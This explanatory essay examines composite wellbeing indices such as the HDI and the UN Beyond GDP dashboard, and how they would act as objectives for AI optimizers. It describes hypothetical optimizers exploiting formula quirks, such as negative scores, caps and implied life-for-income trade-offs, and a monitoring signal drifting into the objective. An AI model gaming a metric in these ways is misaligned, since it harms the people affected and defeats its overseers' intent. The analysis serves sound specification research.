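# Composite wellbeing indices and indicator dashboards as objectives for AI systems

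## Indices, dashboards and what it means to optimize them

A composite wellbeing index is a formula that combines several measured quantities, such as life expectancy, schooling and income, into one number for how well the people of a country live. A wellbeing dashboard shows such quantities side by side without combining them. Governments and international bodies publish both, mostly to describe how a country is doing and to inform public debate. Either can also serve as an objective for an AI system. Someone might ask a system to find the budget that raises the index most, or to pursue some other goal without letting any figure on the dashboard fall below a set level. The system's choices then depend on details of how the index or dashboard is constructed that hardly mattered in a yearly table of countries.

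An *indicator* is one measured quantity, such as life expectancy at birth. A *dimension* is an aspect of wellbeing, such as health, that one or more indicators measure. Most indicators are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for something people want that is hard to measure directly. An *optimizer* is any system, AI or otherwise, that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective.

### Three kinds of measure

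The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced in its *Human Development Report 1990*. It covers longevity, knowledge and a decent standard of living. The first edition put life expectancy at birth, adult literacy and the logarithm of income per head on a common scale and averaged them. UNDP chose life expectancy partly as a proxy for nutrition and health, on which it had no comprehensive data, and acknowledged that literacy figures reflect access to education only crudely.

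The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes a dashboard of national wellbeing, updating 59 measures once a year and seven headline measures every quarter. In the September 2026 edition of its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, real output per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen. Trust in the government was unchanged at about one person in four. Self-reported health had worsened, as had the figures for young people outside education, work and training. The ONS concluded that progress had not been consistent, and it is hard to conclude much more from seven measures that did not all move in the same direction.

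The Better Life Index, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a composite index with one part left open. A *weight* is the number that sets how much a dimension counts in an index, and here the visitor to a website sets the weights. *OECD Better Life Index* (2011), a post from the week of the launch, describes the first version: 34 countries, 11 topics, and a ranking that each user could "brew" by choosing how important each topic was. Every country appeared as a flower with one petal per topic, and the higher its total score, the higher the flower rose. Visitors could then submit their index to a public database and see who shared their priorities, as the OECD explains in *What's the Better Life Index?*

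Let *h*, *e* and *y* be a country's health, education and income indicators. A dashboard reports the list (*h*, *e*, *y*), while a composite index combines the indicators with a function *F* and reports the single number *F*(*h*, *e*, *y*). The Better Life Index lets each user choose the weights, and each set of weights defines a different *F*.

### What GDP misses

All of these are attempts to measure what gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out. GDP is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could hardly be inferred from them (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*). *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, by Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, points out that GDP rises when loggers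 fell a forest or crews clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child or a patient sees a doctor within days instead of months.

UNDP argued in 1990 that income is a means, and that what a society gets out of it depends on how people use it. It cited Sri Lanka, which had a life expectancy of 71 years and an adult literacy rate of 87% on an income per head of $400. Brazil had five times the income per head, but a life expectancy of 65 years and a literacy rate of 78%. Saudi Arabia, at $6,200 a head, had 64 years and an estimated 55%.

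Averages also don't show how income is distributed. UNDP ranked four countries by national income per head, in the order Panama, Brazil, Malaysia, Costa Rica. It then converted the incomes to real purchasing power and scaled each one down by the country's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. This exactly reversed the order, with Costa Rica first at 2,180 and Panama last at 1,724.

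None of this is a reason to abolish GDP, and few people propose doing so. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, credited growth with paying for health systems, schools and infrastructure. Its complaint was that other things people care about have not moved with world output, which has risen every year since 1980 except 2009 and 2020. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, despite strong growth. In Eastern Africa, biodiversity kept declining while income per head rose.

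### One number or many

People have disagreed about what to put beside GDP since at least the first HDI in 1990, when UNDP considered a dashboard and chose a single index instead. UNDP wrote that a fuller set of variables would be ideal in principle, but the data did not exist, and too many indicators might confuse policymakers and distract them from the main trends. It added that people have an overall sense of how their lives are going and do not experience each part separately. UNDP acknowledged that the index's national averages hid gaps between rich and poor, city and countryside, and men and women, and that it had no measure of political freedom, which it hoped to add later.

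In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi criticized both dashboards and composite indices. Marc Fleurbaey's policy brief *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) reprints the relevant passages. The commission wrote that dashboards, especially very large ones, suffer from being a mix of unlike indicators. Most don't show which indicators affect which others, or which matter more, and they lack the single headline figure that made GDP so successful. The commission objected to composite indices because the "normative implications" of their weights "are seldom made explicit or justified", even though the weights themselves are often published. A weight can determine, for example, how much extra schooling makes up for a shorter life. The commission did not choose an index itself, but asked statistical offices to supply the data others would need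 to build different ones.

Two years later, the Better Life Index let the public choose the weights. *OECD launches Your Better Life Index* (OECD Insights, 2011) reports that the OECD's Secretary-General, Angel Gurría, launched it in Paris on 24 May 2011 and quoted Robert Kennedy's 1968 complaint that national product takes no account of children's health or the quality of their education. Letting users choose answers the criticism that weights are unexplained, because each user knows what they chose, but it leaves a government with many rankings and no guidance on which to follow.

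Fleurbaey, who advised the UN expert group, thinks the choice between a dashboard and an index is a false one. If officials work from a dashboard and their decisions are consistent with one another, those decisions reflect a ranking of the possible combinations of indicator values. A numerical function can represent that ranking, so the officials are implicitly using an index. He also thinks an index is of little use alone, because when it drops, people want to know which component caused the drop.

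If a ranking of a finite list of options is consistent, meaning complete and without cycles, it can be turned into numbers simply by numbering the options from worst to best. But officials may leave some pairs of options unranked, or settle hard cases one at a time on grounds they could not state in advance, and then no single function describes their choices. This can be seen as muddle or as a reasonable response to goods that do not convert into each other at any fixed rate.

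The Hot or Cool Institute, a sustainability think tank, defends the second view, though it grants that big dashboards are hopeless for public debate. It observed that anyone asked how Britain was doing on its 44 indicators at the time could only answer with something like 15 up, 12 down and 17 unchanged. It still rejects a single number, because an index that adds wellbeing and sustainability together implies that damage to the planet is acceptable as long as wellbeing rises enough to offset it. It prefers three to six headline indicators that citizens would help choose and that would not be added together.

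### The UN's 31 indicators

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, including Stiglitz, in May 2025. In their May 2026 report, they proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths per 100,000 people; greenhouse gas emissions |
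| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy; life satisfaction; feeling safe when walking alone after dark |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Gini index; women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of produced capital; share of people who say most people can be trusted |

Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so that countries could start with data they already collect. The group chose indicators of outcomes and left out what it called enablers, such as research capacity. It also wrote that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and should be addressed instead through legal and moral commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutions.

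The High-Level Expert Group also acknowledged that when one indicator improves and another deteriorates, or when several improve at different speeds, decision-makers cannot clearly tell from a dashboard whether the country is better off overall, or by how much. (The British figures for September 2026 are an example.) The group therefore wanted a small number of headline indices to go with the dashboard. It noted that any way of combining indicators involves value judgements, that no method is universally accepted, and that different assumptions can give markedly different results. Despite "extensive deliberations", the members could not agree on a headline index, so they printed two illustrations of what one might look like and recommended further work.

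They did not explain why they disagreed. Missing data is very unlikely to be the only reason, because the first of their two illustrations needed only income and inequality figures that are already widely available.

Thirty-six years after the first HDI, UN member states have yet to agree whether there should be a headline number at all. Talks among them opened in May 2026, with Spain and Guyana as co-facilitators, according to the United Nations' overview of the process. George Gray Molina of UNDP recalled that there had been hopes for a single index and suggested that one could still evolve, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported. A paper sent to member states on 4 September, after more than 160 submissions, recorded the same split as among the experts: some participants wanted no headline number, others a few, and others one composite index. On 10 November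 the United Nations (2026) announced that the talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap that leads through thematic sessions and consultations to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### From describing to directing

People who want a headline number mostly want it to influence decisions. The United Nations University (UNU) argues that existing indicators are so scattered that they "fail to steer decision-making". The dashboard is meant to influence decisions too. In its summary of the experts' proposals, *Counting what counts*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), describes the 31 indicators as a tool to inform policy as well as describe outcomes, and calls for their use in planning and budgeting. Both approaches rely on people to read the numbers and then decide, and giving the measure to an optimizer removes most of that human reading.

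When UNDP ranked 130 countries in 1990, it applied its formula to the combinations of longevity, literacy and income that those countries actually had. No one had designed those combinations to score well on the index, which did not yet exist. The formula also gives scores to countless combinations that no country has ever had, some of them very lopsided, but those scores don't matter when the index is used only to describe countries. They can matter when the index is used as an objective, because an optimizer searches the options it can reach for the highest score, even if that score belongs to a combination no country has ever had.

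Suppose a formula gives the same credit for a gain of 0.01 in income as for a gain of 0.01 in health. An option that lowers health by 0.10 and raises income by 0.11 then counts as an improvement, and an optimizer will keep choosing such options as long as they remain available and the formula still credits the two gains equally. Its designers may never have meant to endorse that tradeoff. They wanted a fair summary of how countries were doing, and equal credit looked fair. But a formula that scores every combination of components also sets how much of one makes up for a loss in another, and an optimizer will act on every such tradeoff its options allow.

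Human officials also chase targets, sometimes with bad results, but law, colleagues, voters and some idea of the target's purpose usually limit what they will do to raise a number. A strict optimizer has only its specification. Current AI systems are somewhere in between. A language model asked in ordinary words to raise a country's HDI will draw on much of what it learned in training about what people would object to. How much of this carries over when engineers train or run a system to maximize the number itself is an empirical question.

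How an indicator affects an optimizer's choices also depends on its role in the specification. If life expectancy is a *maximand*, the optimizer must make it, or a quantity that includes it, as large as possible, so another month of life always counts for something. If it is a *constraint*, an option must meet a condition to be allowed at all, such as keeping life expectancy at or above 75 years. An option at 74.9 is ruled out however well it does on everything else, but an option at 80 gets no credit for the extra five years, so an optimizer with other aims has no reason to keep life expectancy well above 75. If it is a *monitoring signal*, it plays no part in the choice. People check it afterwards, and they stop the system or change its instructions if it moves the wrong way.

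In the notation above, an optimizer with a maximand and one constraint picks the option with the largest *F*(*h*, *e*, *y*) among those where *h* is at least *c*. A monitoring signal is left out of this rule so that the optimizer gains nothing by making the signal look good.

The signal can easily lose that independence. If engineers retrain a system whenever the signal looks bad and keep the versions that improve it, they are selecting on the signal, which makes it part of the objective even if nobody wrote it in. Monitoring can also be slow. The High-Level Expert Group put the average delay for several of its indicators at two to four years, a long wait for feedback on a system that may act every day.

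An optimizer can maximize a composite index directly because the index is a single number. To maximize a dashboard of 31 indicators, it also needs a rule for what to do when they conflict, as they will. Someone has to choose that rule, and the optimizer will apply it much more literally than a cabinet would.

### Four policies

Suppose a government asks an AI system to choose one of four policies. The system predicts the country's health, education and income under each policy, and scores each result from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The figures are invented. The example assumes that the predictions are exact, so that any difference in what the system chooses comes only from its objective.

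| Policy | Health | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The table contains all the system's information about the policies but no rule for choosing between them, so the choice will depend on the specification.

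## How the Human Development Index makes one number from several

The HDI is one possible rule for choosing among the four policies. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe the calculation in enough detail for anyone to program it. The first step turns each indicator into a score between 0 and 1, and the second combines the scores into the index.

### From four indicators to three scores

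The HDI measures three dimensions with four indicators. Life expectancy at birth measures health. Gross national income per head, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, measures the standard of living. Education has two indicators. Mean years of schooling is the average that adults aged 25 and over have received, and expected years of schooling is the number that a child starting school now can expect to receive.

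It makes no sense to average years and dollars directly, so UNDP first normalizes them. *Normalization* means putting indicators with different units on a common scale, here 0 to 1. UNDP sets two *goalposts* for each indicator, a minimum that scores 0 and a maximum that scores 1, and places each country between them:

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the minimum | Reason for the maximum |
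|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | No country fell below it in the 20th century | A realistic target for many countries over the last 30 years |
| Expected schooling | 0 years | 18 years | Societies can subsist without formal education | Equivalent to a master's degree in most countries |
| Mean schooling | 0 years | 15 years | As above | The highest value projected for 2025 |
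| Income per head | $100 | $75,000 | Official data miss much subsistence and non-market production in the poorest economies | Income beyond this should not directly raise the HDI |

The reason for each maximum is sensible enough on its own, but the reasons differ in kind. The top score in mean schooling is set at the highest value any country was forecast to reach, while the top score in income is set at the level above which UNDP decided not to count further income. Nothing in the method establishes that these two scores are equally good to have, but the second step treats them as if they were.

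For income only, UNDP takes the natural logarithm of the actual value and of both goalposts before applying the formula. It reasons that income is a proxy for capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that each additional dollar probably expands these less than the one before. The logarithm makes equal percentage increases in income add equal amounts to the income score. Every doubling adds about 0.105, whether a country goes from $1,000 to $2,000 a head or from $30,000 to $60,000. The halfway point of the scale is about $2,700 a head, compared with $37,550 without the logarithm.

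UNDP then takes the ordinary average of the two schooling scores. This makes them perfect substitutes, meaning a country can make up for any shortfall in one with the other at a fixed rate. UNDP thinks this is right because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are very eager to get all their children through primary and secondary school. Benin, for example, has 10.4 expected years of schooling but only 3.2 mean years, which gives it scores of 0.578 and 0.213 and an average of 0.396.

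The second step is to multiply the three dimension scores together and take the cube root, which gives their geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Panama's 2023 figures illustrate the calculation. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components*, the table that accompanies the 2025 report, lists a life expectancy of 79.6 years, 13.3 expected and 10.8 mean years of schooling, and an income of $34,385 per person.

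| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | (79.6 − 20) / (85 − 20) | 0.917 |
| Expected schooling | 13.3 / 18 | 0.739 |
| Mean schooling | 10.8 / 15 | 0.720 |
| Education | (0.739 + 0.720) / 2 | 0.729 |
| Income | (ln 34,385 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) | 0.882 |
| HDI | (0.917 × 0.729 × 0.882)^(1/3) | 0.839 |

This matches Panama's published value, which ranked it 59th of 193 countries. Without the logarithm, Panama's income score would have been 0.458 instead of 0.882. UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* page has worksheets with the formulas built in, where users can enter their own data.

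The latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020. The method seems unchanged from the 2025 edition. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026), an article by an Indian politician, gives India's new figures as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 a head. The 2025 formula turns these into 0.699, which is within rounding of the published 0.700. A return to the arithmetic mean would have given 0.704, though one country's figures can't prove that the method is the same.

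India's figures also show that a user of the index might act on small differences. UNDP's "high human development" group begins at exactly 0.700. The 2025 report put India at 0.685 for 2023, and Bhagatkar notes that UNDP has since revised that value to 0.692. The revision was seven times as large as India's gain from 2024 to 2025. Anyone who rewards a system for raising the index will therefore have trouble telling progress from revisions to the data.

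### Why the mean changed in 2010

For the HDI's first two decades, UNDP calculated it as the arithmetic mean of the three dimension scores. In its 2010 report, UNDP switched to the geometric mean. The change makes little difference for Panama, whose three scores have an arithmetic mean of 0.843, but it matters more for countries whose scores are further apart. Niger scores 0.634 for health, 0.277 for education and 0.418 for income. Its HDI is 0.419, but would be 0.443 under the old rule.

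The main argument for the change is that the arithmetic mean is fully compensatory. A rule is *compensatory* if a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another, and under the arithmetic mean equal gains and losses always cancel out, however bad health already is. A country with top scores in education and income but a life expectancy of 20 years would get 0.667 under the arithmetic mean and zero under the geometric mean. UNDP currently defends using the arithmetic mean for expected and mean years of schooling on the grounds that the two are perfect substitutes, which suggests that it uses a different mean for health, education and income because these should not be.

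Using the geometric mean also reduces, but does not eliminate, the HDI's dependence on how wide its designers made each scale. Under the arithmetic mean, equal absolute gains in the three scores count equally, and the size of an absolute gain depends on the width of the scale. The geometric mean instead counts equal percentage gains equally, so a 1% rise in any of the three scores raises the HDI by about a third of 1%.

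The geometric mean is also harder to explain to the public, and it puts an implied price on a year of life that rises steeply with a country's income. It penalizes imbalance less than people tend to assume. For example, policy C has the lowest health score of the four policies, at 0.50, yet the geometric mean ranks it first.

### A family of means

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the generalized means, which differ only in a single number *p*:

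*M* = [(*h*ᵖ + *e*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ) / 3]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at *p* = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which puts even more weight on low scores. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, so only the worst dimension counts. Values of *p* above 1 put more weight on high scores and so favour uneven results, which few people would want from a wellbeing index.

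If the government in the example tells its AI system to maximize one of these equally weighted means, the system chooses as follows.

| Rule | *p* | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.583 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.583 | C |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.540 | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.582 | C |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | B |

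Policy A ranks first under the arithmetic mean because its excellent health and education offset its very poor economy. Under the geometric mean, it drops to third. C ranks first when *p* is between about 0.7 and −2.2, and B overtakes it below that. D, which is worse than B on every indicator, doesn't rank first under any rule in the table.

The predictions don't settle which value of *p* is right, because *p* expresses how far people should have to accept a bad result in one part of life for the sake of good results elsewhere. Someone can argue for a value from axioms, which are general conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, but then the disagreement is about the axioms.

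Maximizing the minimum score protects the worst dimension but gives no weight to the others. B's lowest score is 0.60, for income. A fifth policy with 0.60 in all three dimensions would tie with B, although it is worse on health and education. Unless the designers add a rule for breaking ties, the system may choose the fifth policy and lose B's health and education benefits with no gain in income.

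Among actual countries, the choice of mean usually changes the index by a few hundredths at most, because rich countries tend to be healthier and better educated too. The choice matters more for options with uneven scores across the dimensions. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers policy A's index by 0.076, about three times as much as it lowers Niger's.

### Goalposts that change the ranking

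Some of the goalposts affect which country or policy ranks first, and which ones do depends on whether the index uses an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

UNDP calculates the HDI as the geometric mean of three dimension scores. Each score is the country's value minus the minimum (the lower goalpost), divided by the distance between the lower and upper goalposts. That distance is the same for every country, so raising the upper goalpost lowers every country's HDI by the same percentage and leaves the ranking unchanged. Raising the lower goalpost can change the ranking because it also reduces the numerator, and subtracting a few more years takes a larger share from a country that had few to begin with.

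Under the arithmetic mean, UNDP would add the fractions, and the distance between the goalposts would set how much each year of life adds to the total. Moving either goalpost changes that distance. (Moving both by the same amount leaves the ranking alone, because every country's score then shifts equally.)

Nigeria and Tanzania, which are adjacent in the 2025 ranking, show both effects. Nigeria has more schooling and a higher income, but its life expectancy is 54.5 years, compared with Tanzania's 67.0. The table recalculates their scores from UNDP's rounded inputs, changing only the goalposts for life expectancy.

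| Goalposts for life expectancy | Nigeria, geometric | Tanzania, geometric | Nigeria, arithmetic | Tanzania, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 85 (UNDP's) | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 25 and 85 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.560 |
| 20 and 95 | 0.534 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.536 |

With the geometric mean, Nigeria scores higher than Tanzania. Raising the minimum to 25 reverses that order, while raising the maximum to 95 lowers both scores but keeps Nigeria ahead. With the arithmetic mean, Tanzania scores higher, and raising the maximum to 95 puts Nigeria ahead.

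It would be hard to show that 20 years is the correct minimum for life expectancy in the index and that 25 is wrong. UNDP's reason for using 20 is that no country in the 20th century had a lower life expectancy, but that reason would support 15 just as well. UNDP's Gender Development Index uses different minimums, 22.5 years for women and 17.5 for men, to allow for women's biological advantage in lifespan.

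The choice among the four policies is just as sensitive to the goalposts. Suppose the designers raise the lower goalpost for health by a fifth of the scale, which for the HDI would be from 20 to 33 years. Policy A's health score falls from 0.90 to 0.875, while C's falls from 0.50 to 0.375. A's geometric mean is now 0.618 and C's is 0.607, so the system chooses A instead of C. If the designers instead raise the upper goalpost so that every health score shrinks by a fifth, C stays first under the geometric mean, but the system's choice under the arithmetic mean changes from A to C.

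Education is an exception to the rule that upper goalposts cancel out. UNDP adds the two schooling scores before multiplying by the other dimensions' scores, so the maximums of 15 years for mean schooling and 18 for expected schooling determine their relative weight. A year of mean schooling counts as much as 1.2 years of expected schooling. If UNDP raised only one of the maximums, that rate would change, and the ranking might too.

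The lower goalposts cause a stranger problem, because the published formula doesn't stop scores from falling below zero. A life expectancy below 20 years or an income below $100 gives a negative score, and two negative scores multiply to a positive number. An imaginary country with a life expectancy of 10 years, an income of $10 per person and a perfect education score gets an HDI of 0.377, close to the 0.388 of South Sudan, the lowest-ranked real country. A programmer can fix this with one line of code that sets negative scores to zero, but has to notice the problem before an optimizer exploits it.

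### What a cap tells an optimizer

At the other end of the scale, UNDP does cap income, so anything above $75,000 a head adds nothing to the HDI. Nine countries were above that level in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Ireland. The published values show that UNDP also caps schooling and life expectancy. Australia has 20.7 expected years of schooling, but its HDI of 0.958 can be reproduced only by counting them as 18. Without the cap, its HDI would be 0.983, higher than any country's actual score. Fifteen countries with an HDI value exceed the limit for expected schooling.

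Once an indicator is above its cap, further gains don't raise the HDI, and losses don't lower it until the indicator falls below the cap. Norway's income in the 2025 table is $112,710 a head and its expected schooling is 18.8 years, both above their caps. A system told to maximize Norway's HDI could give up a third of the country's income and most of a year of expected schooling without lowering the index. It would accept that loss in exchange for one more day of life expectancy, because longer lives and more schooling among adults are the only ways left to raise the score.

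UNDP intended at least half of this for income. It did not want countries to climb the ranking by getting richer and richer, and a cap is a reasonable way to stop a system from pursuing one number without end. The cap on life expectancy is harder to defend. UNDP chose 85 years as an aspirational target, and Hong Kong, at 85.5, and San Marino, at 85.7, have now passed it. Few people would say that another year of life there is worthless. But the formula treats both caps the same way, so an optimizer would too.

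Because scores are capped, the earlier result that upper goalposts cancel out holds only if no option exceeds them. Suppose the designers of the four-policy example decide that income above 0.60 should earn no further credit, and rescale the income scores so that 0.60 becomes 1. C then loses the whole advantage of its strong economy. The geometric means become 0.750 for B, 0.740 for A and 0.705 for C, so the system chooses B.

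## The trade-offs an index implies and how an optimizer acts on them

The *exchange rate* between two indicators in a composite index is how much one must rise to keep the index the same when the other falls slightly. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. The HDI's formula doesn't list its exchange rates, but anyone can derive them from it, and an optimizer that maximizes the HDI will use them to make trade-offs.

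### The price of a year of life

Because the HDI multiplies its three scores together, it stays the same if one score falls by a small percentage and another rises by the same percentage. Let *L* be life expectancy and *Y* income per head. The health score is proportional to *L* − 20, so one more year of life raises it by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20). The income score is proportional to ln(*Y*/100), so one more dollar raises it by a fraction 1/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/100)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the number of dollars per person that count for as much as one year of life:

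value of a year of life = *Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

Education and the upper goalposts cancel out as long as the country is below the caps. For Panama, the formula gives 34,385 × 5.84 / 59.6, or about $3,370. The table shows the results for four countries, based on 2023 figures that UNDP published in 2025.

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per head | Value of one more year of life | As a share of income |
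|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 57.6 | $688 | $35 | 5% |
| Zimbabwe | 62.8 | $3,511 | $290 | 8% |
| Panama | 79.6 | $34,385 | $3,370 | 10% |
| United States | 79.3 | $73,650 | $8,200 | 11% |

These rates are exact only for small changes, because each further dollar adds a little less to the index and each further month lost takes away a little more. To make up for the loss of a whole year, Panama would need about $3,600 per person.

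Under the Human Development Index, a year of life in Panama is worth about 95 times as much income as one in South Sudan. Most of that gap arises because the index uses the logarithm of income, which makes equal percentage changes count equally, and Panama's income is 50 times South Sudan's. If UNDP still used the arithmetic mean with today's goalposts, a year of life would be worth 10.2% of income in every country, and the gap would be 50 to 1.

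Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean nearly doubles the ratio between the dollar values the index implies for a year of life expectancy in Panama and in South Sudan. The geometric mean multiplies the arithmetic mean's exchange rate by the country's income score divided by its health score. In Panama the two scores are close, so the value changes little. In South Sudan the income score is 0.29 and the health score 0.58, which cuts the value of a year from $70 to $35. The geometric mean gives more weight to the weaker dimension, which in South Sudan is income, at least as the HDI scales the two, so it favours income over longer lives there more than the arithmetic mean does.

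Exchange rates between two non-monetary indicators can look just as odd. Adults in Niger have had 1.4 years of schooling on average. If that rose to 2.4 years while life expectancy fell from 61.2 to 56.8 years, Niger's HDI would stay the same.

### The dispute over "troubling tradeoffs"

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, calculated these exchange rates when UNDP switched to the geometric mean in 2010. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he objected that the new index gave much less weight to longevity in poor countries than in rich ones, and valued schooling at many times its economic return.

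Ravallion's summary, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), reports that the index implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of the country's average income, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. The HDI's switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed.

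Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its recorded income was barely above the lower goalpost used at the time, which put its income score close to zero. The same calculation with the 2025 data and goalposts gives about $290, which is hundreds of times higher, although nobody at UNDP decided to raise the value of a year of Zimbabwean life by that much.

Francisco Rodríguez, who led research for UNDP's Human Development Reports, replied in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010) that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a utility function or a social welfare function. Income adds a lot to capabilities while people still lack food, clothing and shelter, and very little after that. On this reading, the 17,000-to-1 ratio reflects only how little income adds to capabilities in rich countries. A shorter version, *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), called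 it "incorrect" to read the numbers as values of anything, because societies may value things besides capabilities.

Rodríguez also defended imperfect substitution, under which a dimension counts for more the worse a country is doing in it. Rodríguez argued that a country should care more about health after an HIV epidemic than before, whereas the arithmetic mean gives health the same weight in both cases. The new formula had lowered Africa's average HDI from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average, which Rodríguez thought too small a change to alter the general picture.

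Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that UNDP could not call the trade-offs irrelevant and also give them as its reason for changing the formula, since how far one dimension can substitute for another is a matter of trade-offs. He preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which also has imperfect substitution but does not take the logarithm of income. Rodríguez answered that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for dropping the logarithm. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi continued the defence in *The HDI 2010* (2011), and Ravallion responded again in *The human development index*.

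Ravallion was right that the exchange rates are part of the index, whatever UNDP calls it. But Rodríguez's explanation accounts for much of the gap between rich and poor countries. In the comparison of Panama with South Sudan, the logarithm alone produces a factor of 50, out of a total factor of 95. The explanation doesn't cover the rest, which comes from multiplying the scores.

### When the index becomes an objective

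Rodríguez's reply is a reasonable defence of the HDI as a description. A reader can learn from the index that South Sudan's people have few capabilities without concluding that a year of their lives is worth $35. But an optimizer acts on that valuation. Suppose a system told to maximize South Sudan's HDI finds a policy that raises income by $40 a head and shortens life expectancy by a year. The policy raises the HDI, so the system adopts it, and would do so whether the index was called a measure of capabilities or of welfare.

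Part of the reply holds, but it is a reason not to give the index to an optimizer. If societies value things other than capabilities, an index of capabilities is an incomplete objective, and giving it to an optimizer is a mistake that UNDP did not make. Someone could instead defend the exchange rate directly, by arguing that $35 a year expands what a South Sudanese person can do and be as much as another year of life does. That may be arguable, but it needs evidence about South Sudan, and UNDP defended the formula by citing general properties such as imperfect substitution.

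The problem gets worse if a system works across borders. Suppose a donor asks it to divide a health budget to raise the average HDI of all countries, counting each country equally. One more year of life expectancy adds about 0.0047 to Panama's HDI and 0.0034 to South Sudan's, because the health score is multiplied by education and income scores that are much lower in South Sudan. If a year of life cost the same to add in both countries, the system would send the money to Panama. With an arithmetic mean instead, the gain would be 0.0051 in both countries. This comparison involves no dollar value of life, so the objection that the index does not price lives doesn't apply.

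A different formula might avoid this but describe countries less well. Eduardo Zambrano found in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, while the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Zambrano traced each problem to particular axioms and showed how to build an index without them. In a yearly table, odd trade-offs may be acceptable if they come with a good ranking. For an optimizer that improves one country in small steps, the trade-offs near that country's current position matter far more than how it compares with other countries.

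### Spending a fixed budget

An optimizer with money to spend considers both the exchange rates and the cost of raising each score. Suppose the government in the four-policy example has adopted policy D, with scores of 0.60 for health, 0.60 for education and 0.55 for income, and has 30 million left. Raising the health score by 0.01 costs 1.0 million, while the same gain in education or income costs 1.2 million.

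| | Health | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Cost of 0.01 (millions) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Spending to maximize the arithmetic mean (millions) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Spending to maximize the geometric mean (millions) | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Resulting score | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.01 counts the same in every dimension and at every level, so the system spends where that gain is cheapest. It puts all its money into health, and would continue until the health score reached 1.00, at a cost of 40 million, before spending anything on the other two dimensions. With unequal weights, it would compare weight divided by cost, but would still put all the money into one dimension until it hit a limit.

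This makes the result very sensitive to the cost estimates. If the system revises its estimate for health from 1.0 to 1.21 million, health becomes the most expensive dimension and its budget drops from 30 million to zero. Costs usually rise as a programme expands, because it starts with the cheapest clinics and the easiest patients. When costs rise this way, maximizing a weighted sum also spreads spending across dimensions. An optimizer whose model assumes constant costs won't account for this spreading.

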